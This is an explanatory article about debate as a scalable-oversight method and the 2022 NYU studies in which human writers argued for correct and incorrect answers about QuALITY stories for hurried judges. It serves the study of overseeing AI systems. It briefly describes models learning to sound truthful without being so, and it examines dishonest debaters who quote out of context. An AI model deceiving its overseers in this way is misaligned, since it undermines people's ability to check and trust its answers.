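# Why single-turn and two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions

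## Debate as a way to oversee experts, and what the 2022 studies set out to test

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two sides argue for competing answers to a question and a less informed judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2022, a group centred at New York University (NYU) tried a simple form of it with people in every role. Skilled writers who had read a long story argued for a correct and an incorrect answer to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story had to pick the correct one. The arguments did not help the judges, whether each side wrote only once or also faced a written rebuttal.

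The debate proposal starts from a problem with human feedback. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image. They can also judge some tasks they cannot perform, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. On harder tasks, people cannot reliably recognise a good answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that ratings from people who cannot separate true answers from false ones teach a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

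Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Samuel Bowman, who led the NYU group, described the practical problem in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. A model might one day propose molecules for treating a new disease, drawing on more literature than any person could read, but the proposal would be of little use if nobody could tell whether it was reliable.

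### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that trains to win will learn to be honest, since its opponent can refute any lie in front of the judge. Irving and colleagues add that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

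One of their examples shows how a weak judge could settle a question far beyond the judge's own ability. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2ⁿ, which would take the judge much too long to count. She must also state how many of them lie in the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After about n splits, they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. More generally, with perfect players and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, not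 as a prediction about people.

The example works because Bob always knows which half is wrong, but real debaters may not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case that Barnes and Christiano identified in 2020, in which the dishonest side builds a long, complicated argument and the honest side cannot find a short, simple rebuttal. The original theory also required a lot of the honest side. It assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their protocols reduce this to a polynomial number, but they designed them only after the NYU experiments were over.

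The judge is the other weak point. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and they may lose track of a long exchange even when each step is easy. Irving and colleagues list both worries and distinguish two ways of failing: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." The judge also needs evidence, since debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the coin stays hidden. When a question comes with more material than a judge can take in, debaters may reveal small parts of it, and those parts must be genuine.

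The 2018 paper contains one formal experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and revealed it to the classifier pixel by pixel, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The experiment did not test human judgment, but the later studies depend on a method it introduced. Debaters cleverer than any judge did not exist, so Irving and colleagues gave ordinary debaters information that the judge lacked. They also suggested settings for trying this with people, including one where the experts have much more time than the judge.

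A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that such experiments should not wait for better models. Two human debaters and a human judge could already show whether people are good enough at judging. They drew up requirements for a suitable task:

- The experimenters must know the true answer, or they cannot score the result.
- The false answer must be plausible.
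- The debaters must know more than the judge.
- The judge must be able to check some facts.
- A complete proof of the answer should not fit within the length limit, since otherwise there is nothing to debate.

Someone also has to argue for the wrong answer. In the original game, the agents choose what to defend and may agree. But human debaters might be honest out of habit, so the experimenters assign the sides. If the honest debater then beats every dishonest one, honesty is the winning strategy.

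### Reading time in place of expertise

If nobody can check the answers to a task, nobody can tell whether an oversight method worked. Sandwiching avoids this problem by testing the method on tasks that experts can mark. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the design in full, building on a 2021 proposal. Non-experts, who understand the task but lack something they would need to do it alone, try to get reliable answers with a model's help. The model has most of the relevant skill or knowledge but does not reliably use it honestly. Experts, who can do the task and will judge it in good faith, give no help and only mark the work at the end. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two human groups. In one of the paper's examples, people with no medical training try to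 get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. If a method brings non-experts close to expert performance, there is some reason to trust it where no experts exist.

The NYU group was working towards experiments of this kind and needed an expertise gap, with debaters who knew more than the judges. Experts such as clinicians and physicists are expensive. Parrish and colleagues considered two situations in which people cannot readily find the truth: dense technical text that requires expert knowledge, and long text that contains the answer but takes a long time to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used the second as their case study, counting anyone who had read the story as an expert on it and everyone else as a layperson.

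The passage is usually a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, which Bowman and colleagues estimate takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The judge is the person who must pick the correct answer without having read the passage, though in later work the judge is sometimes a model. Each side submits an argument, a short text written to persuade the judge that one answer is correct, and supports it with snippets, which are short verbatim excerpts from the passage. In each round, both sides contribute once; the titles of the 2022 papers call this a turn. The long-run question was whether people could reliably answer questions about such a passage when only an AI system had read it and they had to work out the correct answer from what it told them.

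Figures from Bowman and colleagues suggest that limiting reading time can create the expertise gap these studies need. They used questions from the same source, each with four possible answers. People who had five minutes with the passage and no help got 48.6% right, while published accuracy for people who read without a time limit was 93.5%. A language model working alone scored between the two groups, at 59.2%, or 66.9% with more elaborate prompting, which leaves plenty of room for a good method to improve accuracy. People who could question the model in a chat window reached 76.8%, so some kinds of help can work on this material. These averages leave out one of the five participants, who scored 89% unaided and seems to have been an exceptional speed-reader, for whom the time limit creates hardly any expertise gap.

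The gap is also mild because a judge who has not read a story can still understand every sentence of it. The harder worry from 2018, that a sound argument may depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, hardly arises with a short story, so we would learn little about it from either a success or a failure here.

### Why people wrote the arguments

The eventual aim was to supervise AI systems, but the debaters were all human because models could not yet do the job. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, the paper that introduced the questions, noted that most of the best language-understanding models could process only a few hundred words at a time. The strongest system they tested answered 55.4% of the questions correctly. A model that has misunderstood the story cannot serve as the expert, and if a debate between two such models failed, researchers would learn more about the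 models than about debate. In 2023, Bowman said that the group's first efforts had used human debaters because language models "weren't quite reliable enough to be interesting".

Parrish and colleagues used human writers to give debate its best chance. They hired experienced freelancers, selected them through trial tasks, and paid them bonuses whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for. In the first study, the writers earned an average of $21.04 an hour. The researchers also hoped the collection of arguments would grow into training data for models that explain and cite evidence for competing answers.

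Using human debaters makes a negative result more informative than it would have been with the models of the day. If capable people who have read the story cannot help a judge, models that read long text poorly were unlikely to do better. The result still isn't conclusive, because the 2018 argument is about the best possible play, and well-paid freelancers fall some way short of that. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns of the opposite error, that honesty might win only because the liars are unpractised. Honest debaters might also lose only because they are unpractised.

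### The two papers

Alicia Parrish, Harsh Trivedi and Ethan Perez, who contributed equally, posted the single-turn paper on 11 April 2022 with Angelica Chen, Nikita Nangia, Jason Phang and Samuel Bowman. All were at NYU except Trivedi, who was at Stony Brook University. The published version appeared in May in the proceedings of the First Workshop on Learning with Natural Language Supervision, held in Dublin.

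*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) followed six months later, on 19 October. It added a round of counter-arguments, each written to rebut the argument for the other option. Vishakh Padmakumar and Amanpreet Singh Saimbhi joined the team for this paper, and Perez and Chen were no longer on it. The group presented it at the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference.

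In the first study, judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than judges who saw only the snippets. In the second, judges did no better with arguments and counter-arguments than with snippets alone. Both are null results, which means the studies detected no difference but did not show that none exists.

Judges in the first study could see the whole passage for 90 seconds, and those in the second had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could skim the passage, search it for a name, or read the text around a quoted snippet. They differed from the writers in having less time, whereas in the 2018 proposal a judge facing too much material sees only the parts that the debaters reveal. Because the judges could find evidence that neither side had quoted, or ignore both sides, the arguments had to improve on whatever a hurried reader could find alone. Arnesen and colleagues, in *Training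 Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, identify this brief access to the passage as a difference from their own design. Michael and colleagues had already removed that access in 2023 by hiding the passage from the judge altogether.

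## The long stories and the hard questions asked about them

The questions determine how much a hurried reader can find alone. Both 2022 studies took their questions from the QuALITY dataset, whose creators wanted ones that people could answer after reading the whole text but not after skimming it.

### Writing and checking the questions

QuALITY contains 381 texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Three quarters of them are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are articles from the magazine *Slate* and other non-fiction. About 40% of the Gutenberg texts were originally much longer than 6,000 words, so Pang and colleagues cut them off at a suitable point.

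The 22 question writers were freelancers, and most had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four possible answers. The instructions suggested asking about characters' feelings and motives, the causes of events, the lesson of a story, or what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every clear question that most people who read the full text got right and most hurried readers got wrong. About 42% of their questions earned the bonus.

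The readers were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 148 who took a qualifying test, 45 passed. Five of them tried each question. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the text. The text stayed on the screen for 40 seconds while they skimmed it or searched for keywords, and they then had five more seconds to choose an answer. Pang and colleagues estimate that 40 seconds is less than 3% of the time a full reading takes.

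For the untimed check, three or five workers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. They also marked whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a person would need to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. The correct answer is the one the majority chose, with the question writer's answer counting as one vote. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620.

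A question counts as hard if at most two of the five timed workers got it right. This gives 3,360 hard questions, almost exactly half of the total. The share is 55% for the Gutenberg texts and lower for the non-fiction.

The "hard" label depends partly on who was searching. The timed workers averaged 39.5% in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had learned how to search, so some questions labeled hard early on might not have been labeled hard later. Five votes is also a small sample. If all five workers guessed, at least three would pick the correct answer about one time in ten, and the question would count as easy.

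The hard questions also seem to be hard more because the relevant passage is difficult to find than because it is difficult to understand. In about three quarters of their ratings of hard questions, people who had read the whole story thought that less than a third of it would be enough to answer, and often only a paragraph or two. They agreed poorly with one another on this, so the figure is rough. If it is even roughly right, debate should suit these questions, because a debater who has read the story can point the judge to the right paragraph.

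The 93.5% accuracy of people who read without a time limit comes from a sample of 367 questions. Pang and colleagues gave each question to three new readers and took the majority answer, which was correct 89.1% of the time on the hard questions alone. In September 2024, the best system on Pang and colleagues' leaderboard scored 83.1% overall and 77.3% on the hard subset. Much stronger models have come out since, and researchers still use the dataset. For example, *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests models on the 115 texts in the dataset's validation set.

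### From four options to two

A debate between one honest and one dishonest side needs only two answers, so Parrish and colleagues kept the correct option and one of the three wrong ones, the distractor. They used the workers' earlier responses to find a distractor that a writer could defend convincingly. A wrong option qualified if at least three of the five timed workers had chosen it, or if more than half of the workers who read the full passage had named it the most tempting. In about half of the questions, the distractor met both conditions. They dropped a question if none of its wrong options met either condition. Each passage in the final set had 7 to 15 questions, with an average of 13.3.

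Only one of these two conditions ensures that a question is hard. When three timed workers pick the same wrong answer, at most two can have picked the correct one, so the question is hard by definition. A question that qualifies through the full readers' opinion may not be hard, because most of the timed workers may have avoided the tempting option.

The single-turn study seems to have included some easier questions, although both papers have "hard" in their titles. It worked from a draft of QuALITY and mentions no restriction to the hard subset. The published dataset averages fewer than ten hard questions per Gutenberg text, well short of the study's 13.3. The two-turn study built on the same questions, and the group's interactive experiments did not apply a stricter filter until 2023.

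Some distractors were probably also less misleading than the votes made them look. If five people guess at random among four options, one of the wrong options has a 31% chance of getting three or more votes. Full readers also agreed only weakly about which option was the most tempting, with a median agreement of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. How a distractor had qualified made only a modest difference to the judges' accuracy.

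### How much room there was to improve

A judge who guesses between two options will be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of people who have read the whole story gives an approximate ceiling. The 93.5% figure is for the majority answer of three readers on four-option questions, whereas here a single judge chooses between two options. Individual readers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time during data collection, but their own votes helped decide that answer. Removing two wrong options should make the task a little easier, though the wrong option that remains is usually the one most likely to mislead people. A ceiling of 90 to 95% seems reasonable, which is 40 to 45 points above chance.

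But the 2022 judges could search the passage, so chance is the wrong place to start from. The timed workers in QuALITY averaged 48.2% with four options. Suppose that a worker either finds the answer or guesses at random. To score 48.2%, the worker must find the answer about 31% of the time:

0.31 + 0.69 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48

With only two options, the same worker would do better, because guesses succeed more often:

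0.31 + 0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.65

This estimate is crude because judges in the single-turn study had 90 seconds with the passage instead of 40, which should raise their accuracy, and saw distractors chosen to be tempting, which should lower it. Still, it suggests that the arguments could have raised accuracy by roughly 25 to 30 points, rather than 45. A ceiling on accuracy therefore does not explain the null results well.

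The answer options also contain clues to the correct answer. The best of Pang and colleagues' models given only the question and options scored 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. A judge may be able to pick up some of the same clues before opening the passage.

### What skimming finds in one story

Mack Reynolds's story *Spaceman on a Spree* is about Si Pond, the world's last trained space pilot, who retires at thirty and goes out to celebrate. One question in the single-turn study, written in slightly broken English, is "What clearly showed a sense humbleness presented by Si?" The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room, a fashionable hotel bar. The distractor is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet where he received a gold watch.

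A judge who starts reading at the top will soon find the details used in the distractor. The gold watch is in the first sentence, the word "quaintness" comes a few lines later, and the banquet is in the next paragraph. A quick look therefore confirms that the banquet took place. Slightly more careful reading shows that the quaint thing is the watch, and that Si sits through the speeches "grinning inwardly" because nobody can make him fly again, which is closer to smugness than to humility.

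Searching for "humble" finds nothing, but searching for "Kudos" leads to the bar scene near the end of the dataset's version of the story. Si looks around for famous faces and is disappointed to see none. Then the woman two stools away recognises him and is impressed. A judge could work out from these few paragraphs that Si had not thought of himself as one of the celebrities.

Even the right scene does not state the answer, and other lines in the story count against it. Before going out, Si pins his space badge to his suit and reflects that a bit of prestige never hurts on a night out. A judge who read this might reasonably conclude that he was hoping for attention. Someone who has read the whole story can weigh the badge against the bar and the banquet and decide which option fits best, but no single sentence would settle the question.

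### Questions of fact and questions of interpretation

Other questions about the same story have an answer in the text. Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, shows the individual votes for two of them. One is what makes Gubelin, a senior official in the space programme, an outlier in his own time. The correct answer is that he still wears glasses and values things like the gold watch. Searching for his name soon turns up a sentence that describes him as possibly the last man in North America to wear spectacles. Four of the five timed workers and all three full readers answered correctly.

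The other question is why Si's retirement matters so much to the space programme. The story states outright that he is the only pilot and that training another would take months or more. Three of the five timed workers found the answer, one more than the hard subset allows. Neither question is hard by QuALITY's definition, but both could have qualified for the debate study because, for each, two of the three people who read the full story named the same wrong option as the most tempting.

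Sometimes a wrong answer can be ruled out because the story never mentions something it depends on. The example in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn paper asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct option says it is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the distractor says it is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers who argued against the distractor pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with a search box could check that in a few seconds, but a judge who saw only the debaters' snippets would have to take someone's word for it.

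Questions with such a clean answer seem to be a minority. Pang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 500 questions by the kind of reasoning they required, with some questions falling into more than one group:

| What the reader must work out | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Which description fits best | 33.2% |
| Why something happened | 31.2% |
| An interpretation, theme or symbol | 27.8% |
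| Which person is involved | 5.6% |
| A place | 2.4% |
| A number | 2.2% |

The groups only roughly separate questions of fact from questions of interpretation. Questions about causes can be either, since a story may state a reason or leave the reader to infer it. The researchers also sorted the questions without reading the full texts. Interpretation questions made up 30% of the hard questions and 25% of the easy ones, so restricting a study to the hard subset would not remove them.

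The difference matters in a debate because a snippet can prove that Gubelin wears spectacles but can only support a claim about Si's humility. The dishonest side can usually find a supporting snippet too, which may be one reason the arguments failed to help. Readers do agree on the answers to these questions, or the questions would not be in the dataset, but they agree after reading the whole story.

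One of Pang and colleagues' experiments suggests how much well-chosen excerpts can help. They gave a model only about 300 words from each text, using sentences selected for their similarity to the correct answer. The model's accuracy was 78.3%, up from 40.0% when they selected sentences using the question, but still 15 points below human readers. The higher figure probably overstates the value of the excerpts, because sentences selected this way hint at which answer is correct. A debate mostly removes that hint, since the other side chooses excerpts to match the distractor.

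## How the single-turn arguments were written and judged

In the single-turn study, the people who chose the excerpts earned more when a judge picked their side's answer. Parrish and colleagues advertised the job on Upwork, a freelancing website, and received 112 applications. They invited the 26 applicants who looked most qualified to a paid trial. The 24 who finished each earned $36 for completing a tutorial with ten sample arguments and writing ten arguments about a new passage. Two of the researchers scored every submission on how convincing the arguments were, how useful the excerpts were, and how closely a judge would have to read to reach a decision. The team hired the 14 applicants with the best scores.

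### Writing an argument

Each writer saw the full passage in one pane and its 11 to 15 questions in another. Each question showed the correct option and the distractor, and the writer had to defend one of them in at most 500 characters, or about 85 words. The writer also had to highlight one to three snippets from the passage, each at most 250 characters long. Parrish and colleagues set these limits so that a judge could read everything in time. They also had writers cite the snippets in a uniform way, by number, because they hoped to train a language model to produce arguments in the same form.

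Each writer worked on up to 26 passages, and roughly half of the options they defended were correct. The researchers did not tell them which ones. A writer who had read the story would usually know, since individual readers of these passages agreed with the official answer about nine times in ten. But some questions depend on interpretation, and a writer assigned the distractor could sincerely think it was the better answer, so the debates may not always have been between an honest expert and a liar.

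Writers earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus every time a judge chose the option they had defended. The bonus was $0.10 if that option was correct and $0.50 if it was incorrect, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. Five judges voted on each question at this stage, so the total bonus for one argument could reach $0.50 for a correct option and $2.50 for an incorrect one. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per passage and ranged from $2.90 to $15.30.

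These bonuses reward persuasion and nothing else. Suppose that a judge picks the correct option with probability p. The expected bonus per judge is then 0.10p dollars for the writer on the correct side and 0.50(1 − p) dollars for the writer on the other side. The two amounts are equal when p is 5/6, or about 83%:

0.10 × 5/6 = 0.50 × 1/6 ≈ 0.083

If judges were less accurate than that, defending the distractor paid more. Persuading one more judge also paid five times as much when the writer was defending the distractor, so a writer short of time had a reason to focus on the options that looked wrong.

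There is little sign that writers argued less well for the correct options. For the two-turn paper, Parrish and colleagues read four randomly chosen passages in full and rated the original arguments out of ten, based on whether they could think of a more convincing one. The average was 7.5 for correct options and 7.2 for distractors. Two people rated each argument, and their scores typically differed by more than a point, so a gap of 0.3 means little. This is a rough check because the raters were members of the research team, but both sides seem to have made a decent effort. On questions with a clear answer, writers on the correct side tended to build on key quotations, while their opponents sometimes took facts out of context or lied.

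The votes that determined the bonuses came from pilot judges, a separate group from the judges in the main experiment. The pilot judges had passed a tougher test. Of the 140 people who read a 3,500-word passage and answered 15 questions about it, 77 scored above 85%. Of those, 68 completed at least 24 timed judging tasks, and 57 did well enough to qualify. The researchers also used the pilot judges to try out different time limits, and excluded their answers from the main results.

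After each round, writers found out which options had been correct and could see how many pilot judges had chosen each of their arguments. They could consult these figures while writing the next batch. This feedback gave them a chance to learn what persuades a hurried reader, whether they were arguing for a correct or an incorrect option.

### Ninety seconds with the passage

The judges in the main experiment were 194 workers from Mechanical Turk. To apply, a worker needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and an approval rating of 98% or more. Four hundred workers took a test with two questions on each of five passages, which were 105 to 184 words long, and 249 met the 90% threshold. The test selected careful readers of short texts, but it did not measure how well they could search a long story or see through a slanted argument.

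Judges began with only the question and the two options, which they could study for as long as they liked. Pressing a button started a 90-second timer and brought up the full passage, along with any arguments or snippets the judge was allowed to see. Clicking a snippet scrolled to it in the passage and highlighted it, so the judge could read the surrounding text. Judges could submit an answer at any point. If the timer ran out, everything except the question and the options disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to choose. Giving no answer counted as a wrong answer. Judges learned whether they were right as soon as they submitted.

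In the paper's example about the space pilot Si Pond, the two arguments and their six snippets come to about 360 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute, a fairly typical speed, would need the full 90 seconds to read them once (about 50 seconds for the snippets alone) and would have no time left for the story. A judge who was given arguments therefore had to skim them or give up searching the story.

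Judges earned $0.15 per task and another $0.40 for each correct answer. Parrish and colleagues kept the base pay low to discourage guessing, and estimated that someone who was right 65% of the time would make $16.40 an hour. But with only two options, a random guess still earns $0.35 on average and takes only a few seconds, while a judge who is right 65% of the time averages $0.41.

The better protection was the catch trials, easy questions that looked like the others and made up about a tenth of the tasks. For judges who had only the passage, the researchers used questions that Pang and colleagues had written to check on QuALITY's timed readers. Such a question might ask who spoke a certain line, which a judge could find with a single search. For judges who also had snippets or arguments, the researchers took snippets or arguments from another question about the same story and attached them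 to the wrong option, where they were plainly off topic. Judges who had done at least five catch trials in a condition could not continue if they had got fewer than 60% right.

A guesser has a 50% chance of getting at least three out of five right, so this check would not stop every guesser immediately. But only 6.2% of the workers failed it, and the median score among those who had done at least five catch trials was 88.9%, so most judges were evidently trying. It is harder to say whether they were reading the arguments, because off-topic snippets could be enough to reveal a catch trial.

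### The three conditions

Judges answered the questions under three conditions, with the same timer and the same pay in each:

- **P (passage only):** The judge could skim and search the passage, with no help from either writer.
- **PS (passage and snippets):** The judge also saw the snippets that the two writers had chosen, under the option each snippet supported.
- **PSA (passage, snippets and arguments):** The judge saw everything, including both arguments.

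Comparing PS with P measures what the snippets add. Snippets can help as evidence and as links to the right part of the story, and this comparison does not separate the two effects. Comparing PSA with PS measures what the arguments add when the judge already has the snippets.

Comparing PSA with PS tests only the effect of adding written explanations. Judges in PS already get part of a debate, because the snippets are evidence that two opposing sides selected. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, choosing which pixels to reveal was the whole debate. PSA adds about 85 words of prose on each side explaining what the snippets are supposed to show, and reading it leaves judges less time to search. If PSA judges do no better than PS judges, this shows only that the explanations did not help enough to make up for the time spent reading them. Comparing PSA with P tests whether the arguments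 and snippets together help.

The researchers did not test arguments without snippets, or arguments and snippets without the passage. The second omission is more serious because it meant that no judge had to rely on the debaters alone.

Parrish and colleagues had each judge work in one condition at a time and switch conditions over three rounds, in a random, balanced order. Three people judged each question in each condition, and nobody saw the same question under more than one condition, so each question collected nine answers from nine different people. People differ in how well they search a text and may get better with practice, but this design makes it unlikely that a difference between conditions comes from better judges or more practice in one of them.

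### Two cases built from real quotations

In the question about Si Pond's humility, the correct option is that he did not expect to be considered a celebrity in the hotel bar, and the distractor is about his behaviour at the banquet.

The writer for the correct option took all three snippets from the bar:

1. Si sips his drink and reflects that he used to dream of this in his spacecraft.
2. A woman called Natalie notices his space pin, and Si is "disconcerted".
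3. Natalie marvels at meeting the famous Seymour Pond, and Si is "gratified" and struck by her beauty.

In the argument, these become signs that the man feels humbled to be in such a place, plays down his achievements and is as dazzled by Natalie as she is by him.

The quotations are genuine, but they give the argument little support. Enjoying a drink in an expensive bar is not a sign of humility. In *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds, 1963), Si is disconcerted because Natalie, who had been snubbing him a moment earlier, suddenly changes her tone. He may be gratified when a stranger recognises him simply because he likes being famous.

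The snippet about the drink ends just before much better evidence. Si turns on his stool to look at the other guests and, in the next sentence, is disappointed to find no celebrities there. The snippet was already 234 characters long, so the writer could have included this only by starting the snippet later. A judge who clicked on the snippet would have landed right beside the sentence about celebrities.

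The writer arguing for the distractor took all three snippets from the story's opening paragraphs. In one, Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" than a gold watch. In the other two, which are consecutive, he does not share his employers' standards and would rather retire on a limited income than fly again for a larger one. The writer concluded that Si cares nothing for prestige or luxury and wants only enough money for life's necessities.

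This also makes Si sound humble, but the snippet about the watch stops mid-sentence. The next words show that the tangible reward he has in mind is a few shares for his portfolio, and they would have fitted within the 250-character limit. We can't tell whether the writer left them out on purpose, but without them Si seems to want very little, when in fact he wants more money. The next paragraph of the story also gives a different reason for his retirement. He is afraid of "space cafard", a kind of madness that comes from being alone in a cramped ship. Here too, clicking on the snippet would have brought the judge close to the words that weaken it.

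The argument also never describes how Si behaved at the banquet, even though the option is about his behavior. A judge could spot this weakness without opening the story. The writer could have mentioned that Si accepts the watch with "a halting little talk", but quoting the whole sentence would have been awkward because it goes on to say that he was grinning inwardly.

Both writers argue that Si is humble. They disagree only about which episode shows it, so a judge could believe almost everything in both arguments and still not know which option to choose.

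The writers may not have been experts on the whole story either. In Reynolds's full text, Natalie turns out to be an operative who only pretends to admire Si. One of his former superiors has hired her to make him lose his money so that he will have to fly again. The bar scene comes near the end of the dataset's version, so the writers may never have learned this. The answer is the same either way, because Si believes her.

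### No replies and no questions

A reply would have exposed much of this. The writer defending the correct answer could have supplied the missing words about the shares and pointed out that the other argument never addresses the banquet. The other writer could have questioned whether being gratified shows humility. But each wrote without seeing the other's argument, so neither could respond to a particular claim or to a quotation taken out of context. They did see both options, so they could attack the opposing answer in advance. One writer, for example, noted that the story about the alien ship never mentions bounty hunters.

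The 2018 proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. The single-turn experiment barely tests that claim, because neither side can refute what the other has actually written. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that the independence of the two arguments may be one reason some judges found them more misleading than helpful.

The judge could not ask questions either. A judge who wondered what Si had actually done at the banquet had to search the passage in whatever was left of the 90 seconds. In a conversation, the judge could have just asked, and a writer defending the distractor would have had trouble answering.

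### The released arguments

Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct options, along with the judges' answers. The arguments cover 1,472 questions about 112 passages and have an average of 2.4 snippets each, or about 7,000 in total. The researchers held back the arguments about passages in QuALITY's test set, whose answers are not public. They also dropped some questions that turned out to be ambiguous after the writers had written arguments for them.

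Half of the arguments defend wrong answers, so a model trained to imitate all of them would learn to mislead as well as to explain. But the release labels which arguments support the correct option, and other researchers can use the judges' answers to find the arguments that fooled people.

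## Single-turn results: quoted snippets helped, arguments did not

Judges in the single-turn study were most accurate when they had the passage and the snippets but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for questions whose distractor had tempted QuALITY's timed workers, the people who read the full passage, or both. About half of the questions were in the last group.

| Who found the distractor tempting | P | PS | PSA | PS minus P | PSA minus PS |
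|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed workers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +5.3 | −1.6 |
| Timed workers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +3.8 | −2.8 |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +9.8 | −4.6 |

Judges with the passage and snippets (PS) were about 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than judges with only the passage (P). Judges who also had the arguments (PSA) were about 2 to 5 points less accurate than PS judges, but still 1 to 5 points more accurate than P judges.

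Parrish and colleagues do not say how the other half of the questions is split between the two smaller groups. If the split is even, overall accuracy was about 67% in P, 73% in PS and 71% in PSA. Whatever the split, the gain with snippets was between 4.6 and 7.6 points, and the loss with arguments was between 2.2 and 3.1.

The 67% is close to the 65% that the scores of QuALITY's timed workers would predict for a choice between two options. People who read the whole story would probably get 90 to 95% right, so judges with snippets still had 17 to 22 points to gain, and adding arguments produced none of that gain. Counting by question gives the same order, with PS highest and P lowest, whether a question counts as answered correctly when two of its three judges were right or only when all three were.

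The lowest score in the table, 62.5%, came from judges in P who faced distractors that only the full readers had singled out. This surprised the researchers because judges in P had nearly the same task as QuALITY's timed workers, and so should have had the most trouble rejecting the distractors that had fooled those workers. Parrish and colleagues write that they have no compelling explanation. Chance may explain part of the result, since some of the distractors that only the timed workers chose could have qualified through lucky guesses.

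### Time limits and practice

The snippets also saved time. The median judge took 69 seconds in P, 54 in PS and 57 in PSA, out of the 90 available. Adding arguments to the snippets raised the median by only three seconds, about enough time to read a dozen words, while two arguments of the maximum length take about 40 seconds to read. Most PSA judges probably skimmed the arguments, or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the story. They typically finished with about half a minute left, but they weren't necessarily sure of their answers, since they were paid per task and had a reason to work quickly.

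Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate. But slower readers may have needed the extra time just to keep up, so extra time might still help any given judge. The pilot judges, who voted on the arguments during the writing phase, provide a more direct test because the researchers varied their time limit.

Of the 55 pilot judges, 42 completed tasks in all three rounds. The time limit in the first round was 60 seconds per question. Several judges complained that this was too short to read the arguments, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 seconds for the other half.

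Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy across this range of time limits, and judges were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. The small gains from longer limits were largest in P. If judges had only needed more time to benefit from the arguments, accuracy should have risen most in PSA.

These pilots are a fairly weak test. No round compared 60 seconds directly with 120. Between rounds, the judges also gained practice, and the writers saw which of their arguments had worked. Even 120 seconds is at most about an eighth of the time it takes to read one of these stories, and Parrish and colleagues concede that people may have rushed at 120 seconds as they had at 60.

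The writers' bonuses give a rough idea of how accurate the pilot judges were when they had arguments. A writer handled about 14.2 questions per passage, defending the correct option in roughly half of them, and five judges voted on each. That makes about 35.5 votes on the questions where the writer defended the correct option, and as many on the others. If a judge picks the correct option with probability p, the expected bonus per passage in dollars is:

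35.5 × 0.10p + 35.5 × 0.50(1 − p)

The average bonus was $7.43, which gives a p of about 0.73. Judges in the main experiment were right about 71% of the time with arguments, so the much tougher reading test that the pilot judges had passed seems to have made little difference.

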